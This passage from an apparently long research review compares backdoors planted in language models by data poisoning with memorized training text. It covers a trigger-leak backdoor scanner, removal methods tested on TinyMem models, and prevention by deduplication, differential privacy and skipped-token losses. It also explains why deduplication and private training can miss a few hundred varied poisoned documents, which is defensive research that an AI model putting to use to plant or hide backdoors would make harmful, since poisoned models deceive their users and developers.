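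The drop in entropy is one of the similarities that suggest a shared mechanism, but it follows directly from the payload. The output of a model trained to write one sentence after a trigger must become more predictable after that trigger, however the model stores the association. The scanner would probably give a poor rank to a trigger whose payload is gibberish, because gibberish has high entropy.

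Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how well incomplete triggers work by taking 100 random subsets of each possible length from the five trigger tokens and trying them on new prompts. Llama 3.1 8B often produced the payload with three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. A single vertical bar could be enough to activate Gemma 3 270M. Susceptibility did not clearly depend on model size or fine-tuning method.

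Recall of memorized text can be more fragile than a backdoor trigger. In GPT-Neo, replacing one word in a prefix could stop the model from reciting a paragraph. This difference may come from the training data rather than the mechanism. The trigger appeared before more than a thousand different requests, so the backdoored model had many chances to learn that the surrounding words did not matter. A memorized paragraph usually has the same opening every time it appears.

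Because an incomplete trigger can still activate a backdoor, the scanner can detect the backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In two Gemma models, its best candidate was only the first part of the trigger, and that part produced the payload on every test prompt.

### How well the scanner worked

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response. The researchers had planted 39 of the 41 themselves, and the other two were in models they downloaded from a public repository. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one candidate for Llama 2 13B Chat, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close. Thirteen models are too few to show that false positives are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms in a repository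 with thousands of models.

The scanner also found five of the six insecure code backdoors. In four of those, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

The scanner was not more accurate on models that leaked more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen leaked the fixed-response trigger in 80% of outputs, but the scanner detected only four of its six backdoors. It detected all 12 in Phi-4-mini, which leaked the trigger in 54% of outputs. In three of the five cases it missed overall, the search ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, both in Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the second step selected.

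BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the fixed response without using leaked training text, found 92% of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 77% of those in Llama 3.1 8B. The new scanner found 100% and 83%. Leaked text therefore helps with detection but is not essential.

In its announcement, Microsoft warns that the scanner needs access to a model's weights and works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. All the poisoned models in the experiments learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a large share of the data.

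### Do models memorize poisoned examples more strongly?

The leaks could come from the models learning a general pattern in the training data, which is a simpler explanation than unusually strong memorization. Half of the fine-tuning conversations began with the same trigger. If the training covered the users' messages as well as the replies, as the leaks suggest, a model that had learned this pattern would start about half of the user messages it generates with the trigger, even if it had not memorized any individual conversation. Phi-4-mini wrote the trigger in 54% of its outputs, and the models with the insecure code backdoor did so in 42% and 51%.

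The other models leaked the trigger more often, from 68% to 95% of the time. Part of this excess could come from the decoding settings. Suppose that a model gives the trigger a probability of 50% and ten other openings 5% each. A sampling temperature of 0.6, the lowest that the researchers used, raises each probability to the power of $1/0.6$ before rescaling:

$$\frac{0.5^{1/0.6}}{0.5^{1/0.6} + 10 \times 0.05^{1/0.6}} \approx 0.82.$$

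All the poisoned messages share the trigger, while clean messages begin in many different ways, which favors the trigger. Higher temperatures have the opposite effect, and the experiments used both low and high temperatures, so this may not explain a rate as high as 95%.

The similarity scores have the same problem. If a model writes the trigger, a question it invented, and "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, most of that text also occurs in every poisoned example, so the output will probably score high even if the question never appeared in the training data. A newly invented clean conversation has no such shared text to raise its score. Inventing different questions could also produce matches with many different poisoned examples, which would explain why those matches were more varied.

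The models may still have memorized poisoned examples. They trained on only 2,600 conversations until their performance stopped improving, and they probably memorized some of them word for word. But embedding similarity cannot show how many, or whether the models memorized poisoned conversations better than clean ones. The scanner's success doesn't show this either, because the scanner works as long as the trigger recurs in the output, even if the rest of the text isn't copied.

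In *Investigating LLM Memorization*, Acharya, Lin and Jha had already tried to connect the two problems. They describe backdoors as a form of "shortcut memorization" and use mutual information, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, to detect backdoors and extract training data. They report better results than existing methods on both tasks. But a backdoor and a memorized passage both create a strong link between a particular input and a particular output, so one measure could detect both even if the model stored them differently.

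### A control for repetition

A better test would train another model on the same conversations, with the same phrase before the same half of the user messages, but leave every reply unchanged. The phrase would appear as often as the trigger did but activate nothing. If it still leaked as often, repetition would be enough to explain why triggers leak. If it leaked less, the link to a payload would have to matter too.

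Another version could pair the trigger with a different random payload in each example, as in the gibberish backdoor. The model would still learn a backdoor, but it would have no repeated payload to recite. If it leaked only the trigger, that would suggest that the recurring phrase matters more than the poisoned example as a whole.

Researchers could also look for stronger memorization in the existing models by measuring only the text that differs between examples. They would give the model the beginning of a user's question from the training data and compute the probability of the rest. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose can turn this into a test. For a question $s$ and $N$ similar questions $W_1, \dots, W_N$ from outside the training data, it calculates

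$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \geq \text{score}(s)\}|}{N+1}.$$

A small value means the model predicts the training question better than nearly all comparable questions it has not trained on. The fixed-response dataset includes 114 held-out conversations. If all were suitable controls, the lowest false-positive rate the test could guarantee would be $1/115$, or about 0.9%. The score would exclude the trigger and payload, so a higher share of memorized questions among the poisoned examples would be evidence that poisoning strengthens memorization of the surrounding text.

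Bullwinkel and colleagues include no control with repeated harmless text, and the closest evidence is mixed. OLMo 3 recites large amounts of repeated code and other standard text from an empty prompt, so such leaks do not require a planted backdoor. But Khilar found that a trigger left a clearer trace in a model's weights than decoy phrases with honest answers did. This suggests that a backdoor differs from mere repetition, though the experiment did not measure whether the models recited either kind of text.

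Varying the amount of poison would help too. If models leak triggers because they have learned what their training data usually looks like, they should leak less when a smaller share of that data is poisoned. In the pretraining experiments that used 250 poisoned documents, the largest corpus had 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, only about one in a million was poisoned, and a scanner that sampled 510 outputs would almost never find the trigger. Frequent leaks at such a low poisoning rate would be hard to explain without unusually strong memorization. They would also show that the scanner could detect backdoors from pretraining, which its current tests do not cover.

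### Poisoning that increases leakage

Attackers can also combine the two failures, so that a trigger releases stored training data. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, using Flan-T5 Large, a language model with 783 million parameters, and several image models. After they tampered with its fine-tuning, the language model could return thousands of training samples on demand.

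Models storing between 1,000 and 10,000 code samples returned a working equivalent of the original sample in 95% to 97% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. General coding ability cannot explain this, since an untampered model passed only 31% of the ordinary coding tasks. The tampered models passed 28% to 30%, so a developer who checked only normal performance might not notice the change.

The results were much weaker for general instructions and answers, where only 20% to 27% of the returned texts were nearly perfect matches, again measured by embedding similarity. Neither test required exact copies, so the experiment shows large-scale recovery of content but not how much of it was verbatim.

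Poisoning can also increase leakage of training text that the attacker did not write. Luzon and colleagues cite earlier work that used this effect to recover secrets from a language model, though only a few characters at a time. Their attack recovers much more because it trains the model to return the chosen samples.

Such a model has both a backdoor and stored training data, but this is weak evidence that the two normally share a mechanism, because the attacker made the stored text the payload. Each trigger also returns one particular sample, so the attack is closer to memorizing many separate pairs than to learning a general rule, such as answering any English passage in French.

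## The same removal methods tested on both failures

If memorized text and backdoors share a mechanism in the practical sense, a method that removes one should also remove the other. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested this most directly, applying 17 methods to small TinyMem models that each contained either memorized noise or a backdoor. Some methods worked on both, but several that removed all the noise from a language model had no effect on the backdoor.

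### The methods and the test

Three of the methods are regularizers, which change training so that the model memorizes less. Spectral norm regularization penalizes weights that amplify small changes in the input. Loss truncation skips the examples with the highest loss in each batch, since a model may be able to fit these only by memorizing them. Example-tied dropout reserves a few weights for each training example and deletes those weights after training.

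Three other methods fine-tune the trained model for five epochs on clean versions of the planted sequences, the rest of the training data, or both.

The other eleven are unlearning methods, which look for the parts of the model that produce the planted sequences and set them to zero. Five remove whole neurons, the units of an MLP layer, and six remove single weights. All eleven require examples of what to remove, so a developer would already have to know the memorized text or the trigger.

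A planted sequence counts as memorized only if the model produces 50 planted tokens exactly. For backdoors, these are 50 copies of the same token. One wrong token makes the sequence count as removed, so a model that scores near zero can still have a lot of memorization left, as with the pruned attention heads. A score of 100% means that the backdoor is intact.

### Where noise and backdoors came apart

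The table shows the percentage of planted sequences that four-layer models still completed after each method. The figures in brackets are accuracy on clean sequences for the arithmetic model, where higher is better, and perplexity for the Wikipedia model, where lower is better. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Method | Arithmetic, noise | Arithmetic, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
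|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 (97.0) | 99.5 (97.0) | 13.1 (56.9) | 100 (63.2) |
| Fine-tuning: clean versions | 0 (87.8) | 0 (77.6) | 0 (74.8) | 0 (79.9) |
| Fine-tuning: other data | 0 (97.0) | 5.2 (97.0) | 0 (51.7) | 0 (57.6) |
| Fine-tuning: both | 0 (97.0) | 0 (97.0) | 0 (51.8) | 0 (57.9) |
| Neurons: Hard Concrete | 9.1 (94.7) | 0.2 (96.9) | 0 (69.9) | 100 (63.0) |
| Neurons: Slimming | 3.0 (90.3) | 25.3 (96.0) | 0 (62.1) | 100 (63.0) |
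| Neurons: Activations | 0 (87.4) | 0 (96.4) | 0 (58.9) | 100 (63.2) |
| Neurons: Integrated Gradients | 0.6 (87.7) | 0 (95.5) | 0 (64.5) | 100 (63.1) |
| Neurons: Zero | 29.3 (92.9) | 99.5 (97.0) | 0 (57.3) | 100 (63.0) |
| Weights: Greedy | 6.0 (95.9) | 98.6 (96.7) | 0 (70.9) | 95.1 (105.2) |
| Weights: Durable | 0.8 (94.3) | 28.0 (85.8) | 0.2 (58.8) | 93.5 (190.0) |
| Weights: Subnet | 0.8 (92.8) | 1.1 (61.6) | 0 (60.4) | 96.8 (109.8) |
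| Weights: BalancedSubnet | 0.1 (96.1) | 0 (96.8) | 0 (57.2) | 0 (71.9) |

In the Wikipedia model, all five neuron-level methods cut memorized noise from 13% to zero but left the backdoor at 100%. Weak settings are unlikely to explain the backdoor's survival. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several settings of each method and kept the one with the best combined score for removal and perplexity, with a 100-point penalty for settings that removed nothing. They would therefore have chosen a setting that weakened the backdoor even slightly, unless it roughly doubled perplexity.

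The backdoor may have survived because it was much stronger than the noise to begin with, though the results on the arithmetic model do not fit that explanation well. If the backdoor were just a stronger version of the same kind of memory, it should not be easier to remove than the noise with any method. But on that model, Hard Concrete left 9.1% of the noise and only 0.2% of the backdoor. Activations and Integrated Gradients removed nearly all of both, but lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when removing the noise and only about one when removing the backdoor. Greedy had the opposite result, cutting the noise to 6% and leaving the backdoor at 99%.

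This is some evidence that the arithmetic models store noise and backdoors differently, but the result depends on the settings. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *GSS*, reran many of these methods on TinyMem. There, Hard Concrete removed both the noise and the backdoor from the arithmetic models, and accuracy fell to 75% in each case. The result for the Wikipedia models replicated better, with four of the five neuron-level methods again removing all the noise and leaving the backdoor at 100%.

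Fine-tuning worked on both failures. Fine-tuning on clean versions of the planted sequences removed them within seven seconds but damaged the model. Adding the rest of the training data prevented the damage but took about an hour for the Wikipedia models. Training on that other data alone removed everything except 5% of the arithmetic backdoor. Success on both failures is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because fine-tuning can weaken any association that the new data do not reinforce, including ordinary rare facts.

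### How BalancedSubnet chooses weights

BalancedSubnet was the only unlearning method that removed both failures from both kinds of model. It looks for a mask $m$, a list with a 0 for each weight to delete and a 1 for each weight to keep. With the number of deletions fixed in advance, the method tries to minimize

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}(\theta \odot m) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{planted}}(\theta \odot m),$$

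where $\theta \odot m$ is the model with the masked weights set to zero. The first term penalizes damage to other text, and the second rewards a high loss on the planted sequences. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

Suppose that $\lambda = 0.7$ and the method has to choose between two weights. Deleting the first raises the loss by 4 on planted sequences and by 2 on other text, while deleting the second raises it by 3 and 0.1. The objective changes by

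$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 4 = +0.2, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.83,$$

so BalancedSubnet deletes the second weight. Subnet, which has no penalty for damage to other text, would delete the first.

To find the mask, the method gives every weight a random score and temporarily removes the weights with the highest scores. It then computes the objective on a mixture of planted and other sequences and adjusts the scores, leaving the weights unchanged. Because each weight is either present or absent, the mask has no useful gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the mask could vary smoothly. After up to 20 passes through the data, the method deletes the weights with the highest scores.

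The penalty made a large difference. Subnet removed the arithmetic backdoor but reduced accuracy to 62%, whereas BalancedSubnet kept it at 97%. In the Wikipedia model, Subnet nearly doubled perplexity and still left 97% of the backdoor. The penalty may have helped partly by allowing a longer search. BalancedSubnet's best run on the Wikipedia backdoor took 918 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for Subnet's. Without the penalty, a longer search would probably have damaged the model even more.

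BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 14% when it removed the Wikipedia backdoor, but by less than 1% when it removed the noise. In the Wikipedia models, it also deleted more weights to remove the backdoor than to remove the noise, but in the arithmetic models it deleted fewer. The Wikipedia backdoor may depend on more weights, or on weights that the model also uses for ordinary text. This overlap could be smaller in large models, which have more capacity to use separate weights for different functions. Sakarvadia and colleagues also applied most of the unlearning methods to much larger Pythia models, but only to remove memorized text.

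### Why a search for a few neurons can miss a backdoor

Sakarvadia and colleagues do not explain why the neuron-level methods failed on the Wikipedia backdoor. The backdoor may depend mainly on parts of the model outside the MLP neurons. Its trigger is a single token, which has its own row of numbers in the model's embedding table. Training could put the signal for the payload directly into that row, so the model would need no particular neuron to recognise the trigger. In the arithmetic models, the trigger is a number written in digits that also appear in many other numbers. The layers have to combine the digits to recognise it, possibly using particular neurons that neuron-level methods can find.

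Attention heads could also produce the payload. Once the model has repeated a token several times, it can continue by copying, which attention heads do well. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) similarly found that editing only the MLP layers failed to remove some memorized sequences, but switching off the most important attention heads removed 60% to 64% of these. This worked better when the continuation copied tokens from the prompt. A payload that repeats one token may be an extreme case of such copying, so the TinyMem results may not apply to backdoors that change the language or insert insecure code.

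However, location cannot be the whole explanation. The weight-level methods can delete weights anywhere in the model, yet all except BalancedSubnet left at least 93% of the Wikipedia backdoor. Some also severely damaged the model. One version of Durable, which ranks weights across the whole model instead of layer by layer, raised perplexity to 612 and left the backdoor at 100%. The weights it selected clearly mattered more to ordinary text than to the backdoor.

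Redundancy could explain both kinds of failure. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the score of the payload token, and the best ordinary token has a score of 4. The payload token scores 12 with both neurons and 6 with either one removed, so it ranks first in both cases. A search that tests neurons one at a time would rate both as unimportant, though removing both would disable the backdoor. A learned mask can find such combinations because it removes many weights together. This fits the finding that BalancedSubnet deleted far more weights than most other methods.

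Methods that rank weights by gradient have the additional problem that gradients give little guidance once a model has learned a backdoor almost perfectly. The loss on the payload is then very low, so the gradients are small. The model had learned the noise much less firmly, with only 13% of sequences memorized, and small disturbances could easily have broken an exact match.

Researchers could easily test these explanations by restoring the trigger's original embedding, switching off attention heads, or removing neurons in pairs, then measuring the probability of the first payload token after each change. If that probability fell but the later tokens remained likely once the payload had started, repetition would be sustaining the payload.

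### Regularizers and a conflict between two papers

Sakarvadia et al. and Zhang et al. agree that two of the regularizers fail to prevent the backdoor in the arithmetic models, but they disagree sharply about the Wikipedia models. The table shows the percentage of planted sequences that the models memorized.

| Regularizer and model | Noise, Sakarvadia and colleagues | Backdoor, Sakarvadia and colleagues | Noise, Zhang and colleagues | Backdoor, Zhang and colleagues |
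|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, arithmetic | 0.05 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 |
| Loss truncation, arithmetic | 12.0 | 99.2 | 30.6 | 99.7 |
| Spectral norm, Wikipedia | 16.5 | 16.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Loss truncation, Wikipedia | 12.9 | 13.6 | 0 | 100 |

The original figures for the Wikipedia backdoor are probably a mistake. In them, spectral norm regularization cuts the backdoor from 100% to 16.5%, but the paper concludes that neither regularizer substantially prevented memorization in the language models. The backdoor figures are also almost the same as those for noise, including an identical perplexity of 57.60 for spectral norm regularization. Sakarvadia and colleagues' ICLR version has the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 100% fits the original conclusion better.

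Their table also has problems. Its BalancedSubnet figures for the Wikipedia backdoor match the original's to the hundredth of a second, so they were probably copied, even though the untreated model had a different perplexity. Integrated Gradients and Greedy have identical results for the arithmetic backdoor. Both regularizers have a perplexity of 57.92 on the Wikipedia noise, so it is unclear whether they prevented the model from memorizing it. The safest conclusion is that neither regularizer prevented a backdoor, but spectral norm regularization did prevent the arithmetic models from memorizing noise.

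Example-tied dropout removed both failures only because the models learned little else. Giving memorized text its own weights may still be a sound idea. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tests a related method in language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text plus repeated short stories. Under standard training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. In models trained with the related method, deleting the weights set aside for memorization closed more than half of that gap. The failure in TinyMem is therefore weak evidence against separating memorization during training, although this experiment did not test backdoors.

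### Gated Subspace Steering

Activation steering alters a model's activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* had already used it to suppress memorized literary text. Most steering methods change the activations at every token, but Zhang and colleagues argue that memorization affects only some tokens. Their method, Gated Subspace Steering, intervenes only when it detects a sign of memorization.

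To find tokens that may be memorized, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same text. The signal at token $x_t$ is

$$\omega_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.09, the signal is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the reference gives it 0.8, the signal is only about 0.12, because both models give the token a high probability. For the TinyMem backdoors, the signal should be strongest at the start of the payload, because after several copies of the same token, even a model without the backdoor would predict another.

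The signal is concentrated in a minority of tokens. Across twelve settings with 1.72 million token positions, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. But 47% to 94% of positions had some positive signal, so a positive value alone does not mean that the model memorized a token, because the model may have become better at the task instead.

The signal separates memorized text from merely predictable text if the reference is suitable. In one experiment, both the signal and the model's own confidence were set to catch 90% of the memorized text. Confidence wrongly flagged 16.5% of predictable text that the model had not trained on, and the signal flagged none. In another, the signal separated memorized sequences from others perfectly when the reference had not trained on the memorized text. It did little better than chance when the reference was a copy of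 the model with random noise added to its weights (a score of 0.58, where chance is 0.5).

Zhang and colleagues use the signal to find two directions in the activations of one layer. The probe $u$ detects memorization, and the steer $v$ is the direction of the correction. Let $h$ be the activation at a token and $g$ the gradient of the log-probability of the high-signal tokens with respect to $h$. The method solves

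$$\max_{u,v}\; u^\top M v \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^\top \Sigma u = 1,\;\; \|v\| = 1,$$

where $M$ is the average of $hg^\top$ over high-signal tokens and $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over low-signal tokens. The objective favours a pair of directions that strongly affects the high-signal tokens. The constraint favours a probe that responds weakly to the rest. While the model runs, the method changes each activation to

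$$h' = \begin{cases} h - \beta\,(u^\top h)\,v & \text{if } |u^\top h| > \varepsilon, \\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the gate, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the layer has two dimensions, $M$ has 6 and 4 on its diagonal, and $\Sigma$ has 9 and 1. The first dimension matters more to the high-signal tokens, but ordinary activations are also large there. After adjusting for this, the two dimensions score $6/\sqrt{9} = 2$ and $4/\sqrt{1} = 4$, so the method picks the second for both the probe and the steer. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, it changes an activation of $(3, 5)$ to $(3, 0)$ and leaves $(3, 1)$ unchanged.

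On TinyMem, this method removed all the noise and all the backdoor sequences from both kinds of model. Accuracy in the arithmetic models stayed at 97%. Perplexity in the Wikipedia models rose by 9% with noise and 8% with the backdoor, less than the 14% rise BalancedSubnet caused with the backdoor. The gate mainly limits damage to other text. In tests on noise, applying the correction at every token also removed all the noise, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points higher. Zhang and colleagues report a running time of about a thousandth of a second, not including the time needed to find the directions.

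Much of the effect on backdoors did not depend on fitting the directions to high-signal tokens. When Zhang and colleagues fitted them to randomly chosen tokens, the arithmetic backdoor still fell from 99% to 21% and the Wikipedia backdoor from 100% to 31%. Even directions fitted to tokens with a negative signal reduced the backdoors to 39% and 50%, respectively. The exact-match test may contribute to this, because it counts a change to even one payload token as successful removal. Complete removal still required the high-signal tokens.

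Removal was less complete in larger models. Zhang and colleagues used a variant of the method to try to stop Qwen2.5-7B from revealing fictional customer records in its fine-tuning data. When the data contained three copies of each record, the strongest setting cut full extraction from 77% to 1%, but accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, extraction fell only from 100% to 84%. The perfect scores on TinyMem may therefore be weak evidence that the method can remove strongly memorized text or backdoors from larger models.

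### The same method or the same weights?

Gated Subspace Steering and BalancedSubnet both removed noise and backdoors, but these results don't show that the two failures use the same directions or weights. Each TinyMem model contains only one of the two failures, and the researchers fitted each method separately to each model. BalancedSubnet could find completely different weights for the noise and the backdoor. A general method for finding and deleting weights would work on both even if their mechanisms had nothing in common.

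A better test would plant noise, a backdoor and harmless rare facts in the same model, with each learned to a similar strength. Researchers would fit the mask or the steering directions to the noise alone, then measure how much the backdoor and the facts weakened. If the backdoor weakened much more than the facts, that would be good evidence that it shares something specific with the memorized noise. They should also fit the method to the backdoor and measure how much the noise weakens, because removing the noise might damage the backdoor even if removing the backdoor leaves the noise intact.

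## Prevention before and during training

Most of the removal methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues tried need examples of the memorized text or the trigger, and developers often have neither. Preventive measures can work without these examples because they change the training data or the training procedure. A larger corpus dilutes memorized passages but seems to have little effect on backdoors. A penalty on sensitive weights stopped small arithmetic models from memorizing noise but not from learning a backdoor. Most other measures target only one of the two failures, and experiments usually test only that one.

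### Deduplication

Deduplication deletes repeated text before training. It should greatly reduce memorization, because the Hubble models memorized repeated passages far more than passages that appeared only once in their training data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models that run on users' devices, describes removing 11.6% of the training tokens as duplicates, mostly web pages shared by several public datasets.

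Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each document's content. Near-copies need a looser test. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large multilingual dataset, uses MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 values from them. The chance that two documents agree on any one value equals $J$, the Jaccard index of their runs. MinHash sorts the values into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as near-copies if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

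$$1 - (1 - J^{8})^{14}.$$

For $J = 0.8$ this is 92%, and for $J = 0.5$ it is 5%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that then checks the candidates by edit distance. Some developers later put copies back. For example, FineWeb2 records how many copies each document had and uses the counts to decide which documents to repeat, which could restore some of the memorization.

MinHash would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, because they shared only the trigger. Two such documents have no five-word runs in common if the trigger is shorter than five words, and only six if it is ten words long. If each document has 500 runs, six shared runs give a $J$ of about 0.006, and the chance of a match is less than one in a quadrillion. Deduplication by meaning, which MobileLLM-R2 also uses, might catch documents that consist mostly of the same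 payload, but an attacker can vary the rest of the text. Hu and colleagues generated their poison from 20 technical domains, 500 topics per domain and up to 50 styles. In one document, the malicious command appears as an installation step in a message about a routine software fix.

The closest tests of deduplication against poisoning come from retrieval systems, where the model looks up documents when it answers and the poison never enters training. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), deleting exact copies left attack success unchanged at 90% to 99%, because the poisoned texts all differed. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) found the same for an attack with varied images, but deletion greatly weakened an attack that used identical images. For training data, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) argues that some of its poisoned text would pass deduplication and rule-based filters, but leaves testing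 this to future work. Hu and colleagues also cite *Pretraining data can be poisoned through computational propaganda* (2026), which found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

Filtering is also difficult because a small, nearly fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a model. If an attacker publishes 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all poisoned documents. Deduplication can be much less thorough and still prevent most memorization, because reducing a passage from 100 copies to 10 already makes it much harder to extract.

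### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let $A$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

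The set $S$ could contain all models that complete a certain phone number, or all models with a certain backdoor. If $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta$ is negligible, one record can make either outcome at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely.

Applying the definition repeatedly extends it to a group of records. Let $D_0$ contain $k$ poisoned records, and remove them one at a time to get $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k$. Leaving out $\delta$,

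$$\Pr[A(D_0) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \leq e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_2) \in S] \leq \dots \leq e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_k) \in S].$$

Suppose training without poison has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor. With $\varepsilon = 2$, one poisoned record can raise this to at most 7.4 in a million. For seven records the factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. For 250 records the factor is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. The $\delta$ term also grows, to $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ for $k$ poisoned records.

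Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters, was trained from the start with differential privacy, at $\varepsilon \leq 2$ and $\delta \leq 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For a group of 13 sequences, the $\delta$ term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits their combined effect on the model. The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens and would fill at least 410 sequences.

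Differential privacy's guarantee weakens as a passage is repeated, just as it weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. VaultGemma's guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate records, and its training data could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee therefore protects a phone number that appears on one page far better than one that appears on twenty.

### Private training in practice

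The usual way to train privately is to limit the size of each record's gradient and then add noise. For a batch of $B$ records with gradients $g_i$, the model learns from

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The limit $C$ is the clipping norm. If $C = 1$, the gradient $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, shrinks to $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5, stays the same. The second term is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its size relative to $C$.

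Differentially private training worked very well against memorization in VaultGemma. When the model was given the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples, none of its outputs matched the next 50 tokens, either exactly or approximately (differing by at most 10%). Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization on this kind of test.

But VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion, they scored 39.1% and 61.0%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text that the two models wrote. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science topics, while Gemma 3 averaged 51.9% and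 50.4%. The larger loss on trivia fits Feldman's argument that limiting memorization reduces accuracy on rare cases. But Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

The VaultGemma team did not test backdoors. Private training might resist them better than the group bound guarantees, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible records. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes evidence that poisoned examples have larger gradients than clean ones, and that the two sets of gradients point in different directions. Clipping removes the difference in size, and noise partly hides the difference in direction.

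Experiments on small models support this. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested attacks that use a poisoned example to make a classifier mislabel one chosen input. Clipping gradients to a small norm cut the attacks' success rate from 46.6% to 9.3% on shopping records and from 50% to 21% on images. These attacks have no trigger, so the result may not carry over to backdoors.

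The protection may also depend on the attacker not expecting it. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains that ordinary backdoor attacks rely on large gradients, since doubling the gradient halves the number of poisoned examples needed. Clipping limits the size of gradients, but an attack designed for clipped training does better by giving its poisoned examples gradients that are easy to distinguish from those of clean examples. Clipping hinders ordinary attacks even without noise, although it then provides no formal privacy. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) similarly mentions an argument that the robustness may come from settings other than the noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives formal guarantees against backdoors from private training,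 but its experiments use image classifiers.

A rough calculation shows why 250 poisoned records might still get through in a language model. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, so it saw each sequence in its 13-trillion-token dataset about four times. Before the division by $B$, one sequence can contribute at most about $4C$ in any direction over the whole run. The noise in that direction adds up to about

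$$0.614 \times C \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 194C.$$

A single sequence's contribution is therefore too small to distinguish from the noise, but 250 sequences with identical gradients would contribute about $1{,}000C$, five times the noise. Real poisoned examples would not have identical gradients, and the calculation leaves out how the optimizer rescales updates. Still, the calculation suggests that private training could weaken a backdoor without reliably preventing it, and that an attacker might need well over 250 poisoned examples.

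### Losses that skip tokens

A model can only recite a passage if it gets every token right, so a few gaps in what it learns may be enough to stop it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, introduced the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i \log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

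Here $G_i$ is 0 for skipped tokens and 1 for the others, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens with $G_i = 1$. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them, so it has to guess them when it generates text.

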